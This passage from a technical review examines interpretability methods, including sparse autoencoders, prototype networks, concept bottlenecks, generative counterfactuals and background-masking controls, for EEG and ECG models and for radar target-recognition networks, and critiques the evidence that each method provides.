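A network can encode something in its hidden layers without using it in its output. In one of their examples, an ECG contained three extra ventricular beats, which the clusters marked with the colour associated with conduction disorders. The network still classified the ECG as normal, perhaps because the rest of the ten seconds looked healthy. For patient monitoring, this kind of mistake is easier to fix than one where the hidden layers never encoded the beats, because a developer could add a new output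 head to detect brief events.

### Steering EEG models

*Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) built dictionaries for the EEG models SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM. It appeared before CADENCE, which describes its own dictionary as believed to be the first for a physiological signal. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) had already described one for a transformer trained on neural recordings.

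They first trained all three models to separate normal from abnormal EEGs in a group of 3,036 children and adults, reaching AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.954. Then they replaced the hidden values of one layer at a time with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured the AUROC again. The largest drop at any layer was 0.005 for SleepFM, 0.006 for REVE and 0.017 for LaBraM, so the dictionaries keep the information needed for this task. The test is fairly easy, because the models had been tuned to that one distinction, and a reconstruction could lose much other information without lowering the AUROC.

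The steering experiments are more demanding. To remove a concept such as age, they rank the dictionary entries by how closely their directions align with the concept's activation vector. They set the top-ranked entries to their average value in a target group, and increase the fraction *f* of entries treated this way from 0 to 1. Two fixed probes, one for the target concept and one for another concept, track what is left. The selectivity of the edit is the area between their curves,

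$$\Delta=\int_0^1\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}(f)-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df$$

minus the area that results from choosing entries in random order. When *f* reaches 1, every recording has identical entries and both probes must be at chance, so the measure depends on which concept disappears first.

In the second and third layers of SleepFM, removing information about abnormality largely spared information about age, and vice versa. Removing information about anti-seizure drug use was similarly selective in LaBraM's last layer. In REVE, probes could read abnormality easily, but removing it was no more selective than altering entries at random. In LaBraM's fourth layer, removing age destroyed the information about abnormality just as fast, the kind of edit Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call a "wrecking ball". None of the models encoded sex strongly enough for the experiment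 to mean much.

The entanglement of age and pathology, presented as a failure of the representation, could reflect either a bias in the training data or a sound medical rule. If the abnormal EEGs in the training data came mostly from older people, a model could have learned to treat age as a sign of disease. But slow waves that are normal in a small child are abnormal in an awake adult, so a good model has to take age into account when classifying a recording. Steering can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing normal and abnormal recordings from people of the same age would be a better test. The editing method might also be at fault, since another way of selecting entries could have separated the concepts.

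A decoder trained to turn hidden values back into a frequency spectrum makes the edits visible. In an abnormal adult EEG, changing 164 of 1,024 entries lowered the excess delta and theta power and restored the alpha peak. This illustration is helpful, but a more normal spectrum is expected because the edit moves entries towards the average of normal recordings. The decoder recovers the strength of each frequency well but not its phase, so it can't reconstruct the shape of a wave. Epileptiform discharges, which doctors recognise by their shape, were present in 76% of the abnormal recordings, so for most of those patients the decoder can't show the most important finding.

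A clear physiological pattern in the hidden layers doesn't show that pretraining was worthwhile. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) analysed which physiological features four EEG foundation models rely on and compared the models with carefully tuned supervised networks. The supervised networks matched or beat the foundation models with far fewer parameters.

### How large was the edit?

Removing the alpha rhythm from an EEG can change a dictionary entry more than removing a faster rhythm does, even if the entry isn't specific to alpha, because alpha waves are much stronger and removing them changes the signal more. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, found this to be a serious flaw in the common argument for naming an entry after the part of the input whose removal changes it.

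They trained dictionaries at three depths of two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and of DINOv3, the photograph model, which received each EEG as an image. With three public datasets, this gave 27 combinations. They filtered out either the 8–12 Hz alpha band or a control band of equal width, 30–34 Hz, and recorded how often each entry *j* was active before and after. The ratio

$$R=\frac{\text{mean}_j\,\big|f_j^{\text{alpha removed}}-f_j^{\text{original}}\big|}{\text{mean}_j\,\big|f_j^{\text{control removed}}-f_j^{\text{original}}\big|}$$

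averaged 7.33, and it was above 1 in all 27 combinations. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that these models care a great deal about alpha waves.

But removing alpha had also changed the signal 3 to 8 times as much as removing the control band. Cao and colleagues therefore measured the size of each edit,

$$D=\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

where x is the original recording and x′ the edited one, and weakened the larger edit in each recording until both had the same D. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and 8 of the 27 combinations were no longer above 1. REVE kept the clearest preference for alpha, at 1.81. CBraMod averaged 1.41. DINOv3 averaged 1.02, or practically no preference, which is reassuring for a model that learned from photographs.

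The figure of 1.42 also has weaknesses. In one dataset, matching the edits by size meant that the typical "removal" cut the alpha wave's amplitude by only 12%, and a feature that detects whether alpha is present might not respond to such a small reduction. The three test sets contained only 2, 4 and 15 people. The result also depends on how size is measured. When Cao and colleagues kept the full edits and divided the responses by the spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, which reverses the conclusion. Still, most of the apparent preference came from the size of the edit. The same objection applies to any study that compares edits without matching their size, including heatmap tests that compare removing a tall QRS complex with removing flat baseline.

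Cao and colleagues use the experiment to separate three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- Sensitivity means that entries change when someone edits the input.
- Specificity means that they change more for this edit than for a range of other edits of the same size.
- Meaning is the claim that a particular entry represents a particular thing, such as alpha waves.

Their matched comparison shows a little more than sensitivity, but it doesn't establish specificity because they used only one control band. It also doesn't show what any single entry means, since R averages over the whole dictionary. They also found that, in unedited recordings, entries selected for their response to alpha correlated only weakly with alpha power (0.143 on average, ignoring sign, against 0.101 for comparable entries). The average correlation was negative in 23 of the 27 combinations,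 so most of these entries can't be simple alpha detectors.

CADENCE's best entries have much stronger correlations with their diagnoses, but Duan and colleagues never edited an ECG. The premature-complex entry's AUROC of 0.90 measures an association in unedited recordings, and the entry could be responding to the beat's width or the pause after it instead of its prematurity. One could test for specificity by replacing the premature beat with a normal one and comparing the entry's response with its response to other changes of equal size, such as widening a normal beat or adding noise. The label would be justified if the entry reacted mainly to the first edit and kept doing so in a retrained dictionary. Hu and colleagues would add that anyone who wants to explain the network's output needs more evidence, because changing the output by editing the entry doesn't reveal what calculation the entry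 performs.

### Radar

No public study seems to have applied probes, concept activation vectors or sparse autoencoders to the hidden layers of a radar network. Armed forces or their contractors may have done such work without publishing it. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) describes a related gap, the lack of any representation that explicitly connects the echoes in a SAR image to the aircraft parts that produced them.

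Radar researchers have mostly tried to build physical meaning into networks instead of looking for it afterwards. *A Complex-valued SAR Foundation Model Based on Physically Inspired Representation Learning* (2025) gives its model nine components that represent known types of scattering and a tenth that adapts to the data. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) comes closer to analysing an existing representation, because it breaks a recognition network's features into scattering centres, the points on a target that return strong echoes. For micro-Doppler, *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026) tests whether networks that generate radar spectrograms from recorded body movements obey the Doppler effect. Those tests examine only the networks' outputs, and a network can produce the right frequencies without any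 hidden value that represents speed.

The uses of sparse autoencoders closest to SAR are on data from other sensors. *Set-Based Transformer for Atmospheric Compensation in Standoff LWIR Hyperspectral Imaging* (2026) applies one to a network for infrared measurements and checks whether the dictionary entries match physical factors. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a dictionary of 8,192 entries, the same size as CADENCE's, on ordinary images of aircraft. Neither result is strong evidence about SAR, because SAR images contain speckle and are sensitive to viewing angle.

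The lack of radar studies is surprising because the method should be easier to check on radar than in medicine. In a radar simulator, researchers can rotate a tank by five degrees, remove its gun barrel or lengthen its shadow while everything else stays fixed. They can't isolate a single change in a patient's heart this way. They could match the simulated edits in size, as Cao and colleagues did with theirs, and know exactly what each one had changed. Even without a simulator, they could train a probe to read the depression angle from each layer of a SAR network, since standard datasets record it. If the late layers still encode the angle strongly, that might help explain why Shaya's vehicle classifiers lost so much accuracy at angles absent from their training data.

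## Networks designed to be interpretable, and counterfactual signals

Probes and dictionaries help researchers interpret a network after training. Rudin argued for building networks that people can follow in the first place, and she and her colleagues built one, ProtoPMed-EEG, for intensive care, where doctors monitor EEGs for seizures and similar patterns that can injure the brain. It classifies an EEG by comparing it with stored examples. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, trained and tested it on 50,697 EEG segments from 2,711 patients. Its six classes are seizures, lateralized and generalized periodic discharges (sharp waves that repeat at regular intervals), lateralized and generalized rhythmic delta activity (trains of slow waves), and everything else. Experts often disagree about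 these patterns (two raters gave the same label 52% of the time on average), so the researchers took the majority vote as the correct answer.

### How stored examples become a score

A feature extractor, which is an ordinary network with many layers, turns each EEG *x* into a list f(x) of 1,275 numbers. The stored examples, or prototypes, are lists p_k of the same length, and each corresponds to a real EEG with at least 20 expert votes. The network takes the cosine of the angle θ_k between the two lists as their similarity, multiplies it by a learned weight called the affinity, and adds up the results for each class *c*:

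$$\text{score}_c=\sum_k a_{k,c}\cos\theta_k,\qquad \cos\theta_k=\frac{f(x)\cdot p_k}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert p_k\rVert}$$

A last step converts the six scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the power of the score.

The doctor's screen shows this arithmetic for the top three prototypes. In one example, which the network classified as lateralized periodic discharges, the first prototype had a similarity of 0.911 (an angle of about 24 degrees) and an affinity of 0.430, so it added 0.911 × 0.430 ≈ 0.392 to the score. The second added 0.900 × 0.371 ≈ 0.334, and the third added 0.760 × 0.548 ≈ 0.416. The third added the most, even though it was the least similar, because it had the largest affinity.

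Together the three prototypes add 1.14. The network gave this class a probability of at least 94%, which requires a lead of at least ln(0.94/0.06) ≈ 2.75 over the runner-up. The rest of that lead must come from other prototypes, or from the weights that link these three to the other classes.

Some prototypes belong to two classes, such as seizure and lateralized periodic discharges. Barnett and colleagues note that discharges occurring twice a second are more dangerous than those occurring once a second, and that the faster ones tend to match these mixed prototypes. A doctor could learn more from such a match than from the class label.

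On the test set, ProtoPMed-EEG did at least as well in every class as SPaRCNet, the best earlier black-box network for the task:

| Pattern | AUROC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUROC, SPaRCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Generalized periodic discharges | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | 0.93 | 0.92 |
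| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The comparison favours ProtoPMed-EEG because its feature extractor started from SPaRCNet's weights and was trained further. Training SPaRCNet for longer on the same EEGs would show how much of the gain came from the prototypes. Still, adding them didn't lower accuracy. The average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on 1,500 EEG segments from a second hospital.

### Why two EEGs count as similar

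Barnett and colleagues write that their explanations have perfect fidelity, meaning that the explanation is the calculation. This is true of the last step, where anyone can check the multiplication, but the feature extractor is as opaque as any other network. A doctor who sees two EEGs and a similarity of 0.911 doesn't know whether they match in the rate of the discharges, their height, or electrical interference in both recordings. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps are interpretable and that doctors have to infer how the network weighs such qualities.

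The researchers took each test EEG and found its ten nearest neighbours by the network's measure of similarity. For generalized periodic discharges, 87% of the neighbours had the same majority label as the test EEG. For seizures, only 31% did. That was better than SPaRCNet's 23%, but most of the EEGs the network placed closest to a seizure still had a different majority label.

Editing the EEG would be more informative than drawing a heatmap of the similarity, which would have the same problems as other heatmaps. A developer could slow the discharges from two per second to one, without changing their shape, and see whether the similarity drops.

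### Prototypes and concepts for ECGs

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) describes ProSeNet, an early prototype network for ECGs that classified single heartbeats. One of its prototypes (stored examples) was a premature ventricular beat followed by a long pause, and two independent cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. Whole ECGs are harder because one recording can have several diagnoses. If two patients each have both atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block, a high similarity between their ECGs doesn't show which diagnosis it supports. ProtoECGNet (2025) applies case-based classification to ECGs with multiple labels, and *ProtoSSL* (2026) adds self-supervised pretraining to prototype models.

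A concept bottleneck network explains itself with named properties instead of examples. It first estimates a value ĉ_j for each concept, such as "the P wave is missing" or "the QRS complex is wide", and then computes the diagnosis from those values alone:

$$\text{score}=b+\sum_j w_j\,\hat c_j(x)$$

A cardiologist who sees that the network has overlooked a P wave can correct that concept's value and recompute the score. Choosing the concepts is difficult because, as Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) point out in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, the most predictive ones may not match an expert's intuition. Their method proposes several sets of concepts and lets the expert choose. This is safer than letting an expert choose the most sensible of several heatmaps, because each set of concepts actually produces its model's predictions.

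Concept values can also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Suppose a network reports a 91% probability of a wide QRS complex for older patients and 89% for younger patients whose QRS complex is equally wide. Both numbers look right to a cardiologist, but the next layer can use the difference to estimate age. Measuring the QRS complex with a fixed algorithm would prevent this, as in the simple models Hughes and colleagues built for low ejection fraction.

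Developers sometimes widen the bottleneck by giving each concept several numbers instead of one. *ShifaMind* (2026), which describes a network for assigning diagnosis codes, warns that this weakens the part people can inspect. The network shows clinicians a single value per concept, but a separate output head computes these values. A clinician could therefore approve a list of concepts even though the values shown had no effect on the diagnosis.

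Another approach rewrites a trained network exactly, without retraining it. Snyder and Vishwanath (2020), in *Interpretable Factorization for Neural Network ECG Models*, express a network that recognises normal heartbeats as minimums and maximums of smaller functions. The minimum of two functions is positive only if both are, so it works like "and", and the maximum works like "or". The result could in principle be read as "normal if there is no ST elevation and no long QT interval". However, the smaller functions are themselves black boxes, so people still have to work out what each one detects.

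### Models that draw the ECG from a few factors

A variational autoencoder compresses an ECG into a short list of numbers, called factors, and draws the ECG again from that list. Its encoder gives each factor a mean and a spread, and its decoder does the drawing. In the version that Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, used, training minimises an error of the form

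$$\text{error in the redrawn ECG}+\gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}-C\big|$$

where D_KL measures how much information the factors hold about the ECG, C is a target that rises during training, and γ sets the strength of the constraint. A low target at the start encourages each factor to represent a separate kind of variation.

Researchers can find out what a factor means by changing its value, keeping the others fixed, and looking at the ECG that the decoder produces. The change might make the T wave taller or the PR interval longer. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose entries researchers have to interpret from correlations. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues encoded a heartbeat in 25 factors, many of which they could interpret (*Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, 2021). Van de Leur, Bos and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder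 on 1.1 million ECGs because they considered heatmaps too inaccurate for clinicians, and called the result the FactorECG (*Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*).

Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained their model on more than three million ECGs from Boston and Brazil, reducing each to one averaged heartbeat. The model redrew these heartbeats from 80 factors with an average error of 0.006 millivolts. They then added a second model, SCAN, that links the factors to a patient characteristic in both directions. It can estimate age from an ECG and draw how the typical ECG changes with age, with a longer PR interval and smaller QRS complexes at older ages.

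The factors omit some of the signal. One averaged beat can't show an irregular rhythm, and the autoencoder smooths away small, fast variations. Some of these variations come from muscle activity, which a diagnostic network shouldn't use, but others could be undescribed signs of disease.

### Splitting a radar target into physical parts

Radar engineers can start from a physical model in which a vehicle's echo at high frequencies is roughly the sum of echoes from a few scattering centres. The strength of each echo varies with frequency *f* as (f/f_c)^α, where f_c is the radar's centre frequency and α depends on the scattering centre's shape. A dihedral (two plates meeting at a right angle) has α = 1 and a measurable length. A trihedral (the corner of three plates) also has α = 1, and a sphere has α = 0, but neither has a length.

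*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* builds these parts into a recognition network. An algorithm fits scattering centres to each image, sorts them into groups (normally six), and draws an image of each group alone. The network also processes these images to get the features that each group should produce. In the first stage, training pushes the network to split the features of the whole image into pieces that match those of the groups. In the second, a matrix factorisation refines the split. A final layer weights the pieces and adds them up to identify the target.

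The method identified 99.96% of the MSTAR test images when trained on 220 images per class, and 80.70% when trained on five. The test images were taken at a depression angle only two degrees from that of the training images, so these results don't address the larger changes that made Shaya's classifiers fail. On a set of ship images, accuracy was 85.14%, but the network recognised none of the 165 general cargo ships and only 31% of the fishing vessels. Its readable final layer didn't prevent these errors, though it might help a developer find their cause.

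It is also uncertain whether the pieces correspond to the physical shapes they are named after. Echoes add up, but the features of a nonlinear network generally don't, so f(a + b) differs from f(a) + f(b). Training makes the pieces match approximately, with small reported errors, but this doesn't show that the "dihedral" piece would vanish if the dihedral were removed from the vehicle. A radar simulator could test this. One of the two grouping methods uses every fitted parameter, including position and brightness, so a group can mix different shapes, such as dihedrals and spheres.

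### What interpretability costs

A fair test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy should use the same patients and tasks for every model. Patlatzoglou and colleagues did this by training six models, each more constrained than the last, on identical splits of the data to estimate age, sex and the risk of death within five years. For age, the table gives the average error in years, so lower is better.

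| Model | Age (error) | Sex (AUROC) | Death (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network, ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Black-box network, one averaged beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Black-box network, beat redrawn from factors | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small black-box network on the factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum of the factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

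Accuracy falls almost steadily across the steps. For predicting age, going from the full ECG to 80 factors adds about 0.9 years of error, and replacing the small network with a weighted sum adds another 1.7. Most of the information about age was therefore still in the factors, but a weighted sum couldn't extract all of it. For predicting death, discarding the rhythm lowers accuracy by 0.03, redrawing the beat lowers it by another 0.03, and using the weighted sum lowers it by another 0.05.

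This is good evidence that interpretable models are less accurate on these three tasks. None of the tasks has an accepted rule for reading the answer from an ECG, so they are probably hard cases for interpretable models. Low ejection fraction has no such rule either, yet the best of Hughes and colleagues' simple models matched their network, and the simple models lost less accuracy than the network on patients from elsewhere. Patlatzoglou and colleagues tested on patients from one hospital, so they couldn't have detected an advantage of that kind.

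How much accuracy an interpretable network loses seems to depend on how much of its calculation people want to follow. ProtoPMed-EEG kept its accuracy but left the feature extractor unconstrained. SCAN can show how the whole ECG changes with age, but its age estimates were off by 3.3 years more than those of the best black box. Rudin's claim that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes therefore holds for the final step of an EEG classifier, but not for a fully readable model of age.

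### Changing the ECG until the answer changes

A developer who keeps the more accurate black box can still examine it with counterfactual signals. A counterfactual signal is an input modified to show what change would alter the network's output. For example, it can show how a taller T wave would affect the score, provided that the modified ECG is realistic.

Generative models are the usual way to get realistic alterations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions*, describe a framework called GCX that uses StyleGAN2, a generator originally designed for photographs. Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, give the steps for a closely related system. They trained a generator G on 300,000 ECGs to turn a list of numbers *w* into a twelve-lead ECG, while a second network tried to tell its output from real recordings.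 An encoder E does the reverse and finds the list that best reproduces a given ECG. Starting from w₀ = E(x), the system repeatedly adjusts the list:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla_{w}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(G(w_t)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here f is the diagnostic network, which stays fixed, and η is the step size. The error CE is small when f gives the target diagnosis a high probability. After enough steps, G(w) is an ECG that the network classifies differently.

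Lee and colleagues first checked the framework on six networks that each measure one simple feature, such as the height of the T wave or the time between beats. When they raised the network's estimate of T-wave height, the T wave in the generated ECG grew, and the other five networks also gave the expected result. This shows that the search changes the right feature, but showing that it leaves other features unchanged would also require reporting what happened to the P wave while the T wave grew.

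They then tried a network that estimates blood potassium and one that detects atrial fibrillation. In 1,000 ECGs, Jang, Song and Jo measured these average changes for similar networks:

| Network | Feature | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | P-wave height (mV) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Atrial fibrillation | Variation between beats (ms) | 46 | 85 |
| High potassium | T-wave height (mV) | 0.18 | 0.58 |
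| High potassium | QRS duration (ms) | 96 | 122 |

All four changes are textbook signs of high potassium. But Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, an earlier account of GCX, that other known signs, such as a slow heart rate, didn't appear. Either the network doesn't use them or the search failed to produce them. The researchers also acknowledge that the generator can draw patterns no heart produces. They work for Medical AI, a company in Seoul, and can't disclose the algorithm that measured the ECG features, so others can't fully repeat the check.

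### Changes that come from the generator

The generator has learned which features occur together in real patients, such as the missing P waves and irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation, so a step that shrinks the P waves may also disturb the rhythm. If the diagnostic network used only the P waves, the counterfactual could still show both changes, and a cardiologist would wrongly conclude that the network had learned both signs. To find out which signs the network uses, a developer could erase the P waves while keeping the rhythm, then disturb the rhythm while keeping the P waves, and compare the network's scores.

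In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) present a counterfactual that raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. It had smaller P waves and an irregular rhythm, but its waveform also varied in ways they could not attribute directly to atrial fibrillation. This variation could be a shortcut the network relies on or a by-product of the generator, and a reader can't tell which from the picture alone.

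The search formula makes by-products more likely because it doesn't penalise changes unnecessary for the new diagnosis. The table of average changes compares counterfactuals with the original ECGs, so it also includes the slight changes that the encoder and generator make before the search begins. Comparing G(w) with G(w₀) would isolate the effect of the search. The generator can also hide a fault in the network. If the network relies on electrical hum that the generator never produces, the search has to change the network's output some other way, perhaps with a medically sensible wave.

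Researchers who work on images and graphs worry about another failure. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) warns that the smallest change that flips a classifier may exploit a quirk in its weights and say little about how it usually decides. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) tests for this with a second classifier:

$$\text{non-adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{counterfactuals that also flip the second classifier}}{\text{counterfactuals that flip the first}}$$

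If 80 counterfactuals flip the first classifier and 60 of them also flip the second, the rate is 0.75. This test would be easy to run on ECG networks, but two networks trained on the same hospital's data may share a shortcut, and a counterfactual that exploits the shortcut would then pass. The test can also penalise an accurate explanation of behaviour unique to the first network, which is what a hospital checking that network most needs to know about.

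Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generators at all, because that means explaining one black box with another. For a scan classified as healthy, their method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased and identifies a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the diseased classification. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until the classification flips. Each change can be traced to a real scan, and a user can restrict the edits to one region. Kelly and colleagues accept that the result may look unrealistic, because their aim is to expose the classifier's weaknesses, not to depict a disease. However, a small, unrealistic patch that flips the classification is the kind of change most likely to exploit a quirk of the classifier, so their method needs the second-classifier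 test at least as much as a generator does.

For ECGs, *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) builds counterfactuals from stored examples. It uses approximate Shapley values to choose which parts of the ECG to change and takes the replacements from prototype ECGs. Three cardiology experts gave positive initial feedback. The changes are few and come from real recordings, so they are easier to check than a fully redrawn ECG. But the method changes only the parts with high Shapley values, so if those values miss what the network relies on, the counterfactual may miss it too.

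## Experiments that remove part of the signal to expose shortcuts

A counterfactual ECG can miss a shortcut if the generator never reproduces it. A cruder experiment avoids this problem by deleting the part of the signal that should matter, such as the vehicle in a radar image, and measuring how often a network still classifies the vehicle correctly. If it does much better than chance, something other than the vehicle predicts the answer.

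Networks learn shortcuts because training only reduces errors on the collected data. If one kind of tank always stood on the same patch of grass, recognizing the grass reduces errors as much as recognizing the turret. A test on images from the same collection can't reveal the problem because they show the same grass, so the errors appear only when the tank is imaged somewhere else.

### Hiding the target, or everything else

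Researchers train the same kind of network separately on full images, background-only images with the target blanked out, and target-only images with everything else blanked out. They test each network on the same kind of images it was trained on, so no network is tested on blanked areas that were absent from its training images. They then compare its accuracy with chance, which is 10% for ten equally common vehicles.

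A heatmap only ranks the parts of one input, so it can rank the vehicle highest even when the network could have identified it from the grass alone. Measuring accuracy on the background alone tests directly whether the grass is enough, across a whole test set.

High accuracy from a network retrained on backgrounds alone shows that the background contains information about the label and that this kind of network can learn it. A network trained on full images might still ignore the background, because it could learn from the vehicle instead. Blanking the background for an already trained network has the same drawback as perturbation tests of heatmaps, since the input no longer resembles the training data. A better way to test whether a network uses a cue is to break the link between the cue and the label, for example by imaging the same vehicles on new ground.

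### Radar images without the vehicle

Shaya ran these controls on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The network was a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on photographs, and each figure is an average over three training runs. The mask was a square centred on the vehicle, and it was the same size for every image in a test, so it couldn't reveal how big the vehicle was.

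| Test (accuracy in %) | Full image | Background only | Target only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | – | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

In the MSTAR background-only test, the network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time when a blank square covered all but a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. With a smaller square that left a frame twice as wide, accuracy was 74.9%. Ground farther from the vehicle therefore also contains information that identifies it.

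Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR aren't always centered in the image, so the position of the blank square could reveal the class. Shaya checked this by training a network on the outline of the mask alone. It scored 5.2%, so position explains little of the 63.3%.

Two other things might explain more of the background-only accuracy. The standard ATRNet-STAR test assigns images to training and test sets at random, and images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a network could recognise the patch of ground where a vehicle stood. The vehicle's shadow may also extend beyond the square, because at a depression angle of 15 degrees a shadow on flat ground is 1/tan 15° ≈ 3.7 times as long as the vehicle is tall. Shadows are probably not the main cue, though, because they would accompany the vehicle into new scenes, where background-only accuracy collapsed.

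Shaya trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested them on images from a factory, a city and woodland. With full images, accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on images from the new scenes. Hiding the surroundings raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, with gains in all three. This is better evidence that the full-image network uses the background, although unfamiliar clutter could also lower the accuracy of a network that had learned no shortcut.

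However, the background accounts for only a small part of the failure. Target-only accuracy also fell by 64 points, from 94.7% to 30.8%. One reason may be that the target-only images still contain a lot of ground. The visible square is 80 × 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle is 45 × 45, so about two thirds of the visible area isn't vehicle. Masks that follow the vehicle's outline would isolate the target better.

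Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on SAR images. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, about 6 and 4 points more than ConvNeXt, although the two models were nearly equal on full images. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, and suggests that it learned terrain texture during pretraining, when it was trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. But the result shows only that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when the vehicle is hidden. In new scenes, hiding the surroundings improved SARATR-X by 9.3 points (from 16.8% to 26.1%) and ConvNeXt by 8.0, so the two may depend on the background to a similar degree in normal use.

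Background controls also can't detect a shortcut based on viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types, 30 of them shown at both 15 and 60 degrees and the other ten only at 15. At 60 degrees, accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The networks labelled 89.5% of the 60-degree images of the ten as one of the other 30 types, whereas random guessing would give 75%. They had apparently learned to associate the steep angle with the 30 types they had seen from it. An operator would get the name of one of those 30, with no sign that the reference library lacked steep-angle images of the actual vehicle.

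### Twenty years of warnings and some corrections

Radar engineers have known about the problem with the MSTAR background since soon after the dataset came out. According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground that the training and test images shared. They warned against applying MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the ground alone, and its accuracy exceeded 40%. Belloni and colleagues (2021) altered the images given to an already trained network. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the ground, and to 27% when they masked the target.

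Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided every MSTAR image into target, shadow and clutter (the echoes from the surrounding ground) and used Shapley values to measure each region's contribution, replacing absent regions with noise. The values are easy to calculate exactly because three regions have only eight combinations. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution, and in four of them it contributed more than the target. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest clutter share. These shares depend on the noise used to replace absent regions.

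Part of the cue is simply brightness. Li and colleagues compute a signal-to-clutter ratio in decibels,

$$\text{SCR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean brightness of target}}{\text{mean brightness of clutter}}$$

which is about 12 for a vehicle four times as bright as the ground. The ratio differs between vehicle types but is similar for the same type in the training and test images, so it helps to identify the type. As a correction, they rescaled the clutter to give every image a random ratio from the same narrow range, such as 11 to 14 decibels. An image with a ratio of 15 that draws 12 gets clutter 10^(3/20) ≈ 1.4 times as bright. This reduced the clutter's share of the credit, but the larger networks still relied on it, probably through its texture, which rescaling leaves intact.

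*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that weights the first one's features, aiming to strengthen those that come from the vehicle. Accuracy on MSTAR rose for all four networks tested, in one case from 92.8% to 98.6%. But the second network learns these weights by reducing classification errors, and nothing in its training identifies which features belong to the vehicle. If the ground predicts the class, the second network could strengthen the ground's features instead. Better accuracy on MSTAR can't rule this out, because the ground would predict the class in the test images too. A background-only control or a test on a new scene could have ruled it out, but the paper includes neither.

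Shaya lists other corrections, such as pasting vehicles onto different ground during training, and all of those studies also used MSTAR. The best published accuracy in the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR for networks that use ordinary brightness images is 33.6%, hardly better than the 30.8% Shaya got by cropping. Corrections can reduce the use of background, but they haven't made recognition reliable on new ground.

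In micro-Doppler radar, researchers can shift a cue instead of removing it. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, trained two networks on 1,752 recordings of six activities. They then shifted the whole spectrum of a recording of someone picking up an object away from zero velocity, which keeps the pattern of the movement but makes the person seem to travel. Both networks then classified the person as walking with very high confidence. Whether relying on apparent travel is a shortcut depends on what the network is for, since people who walk usually travel, but such a network could miss someone walking on a treadmill.

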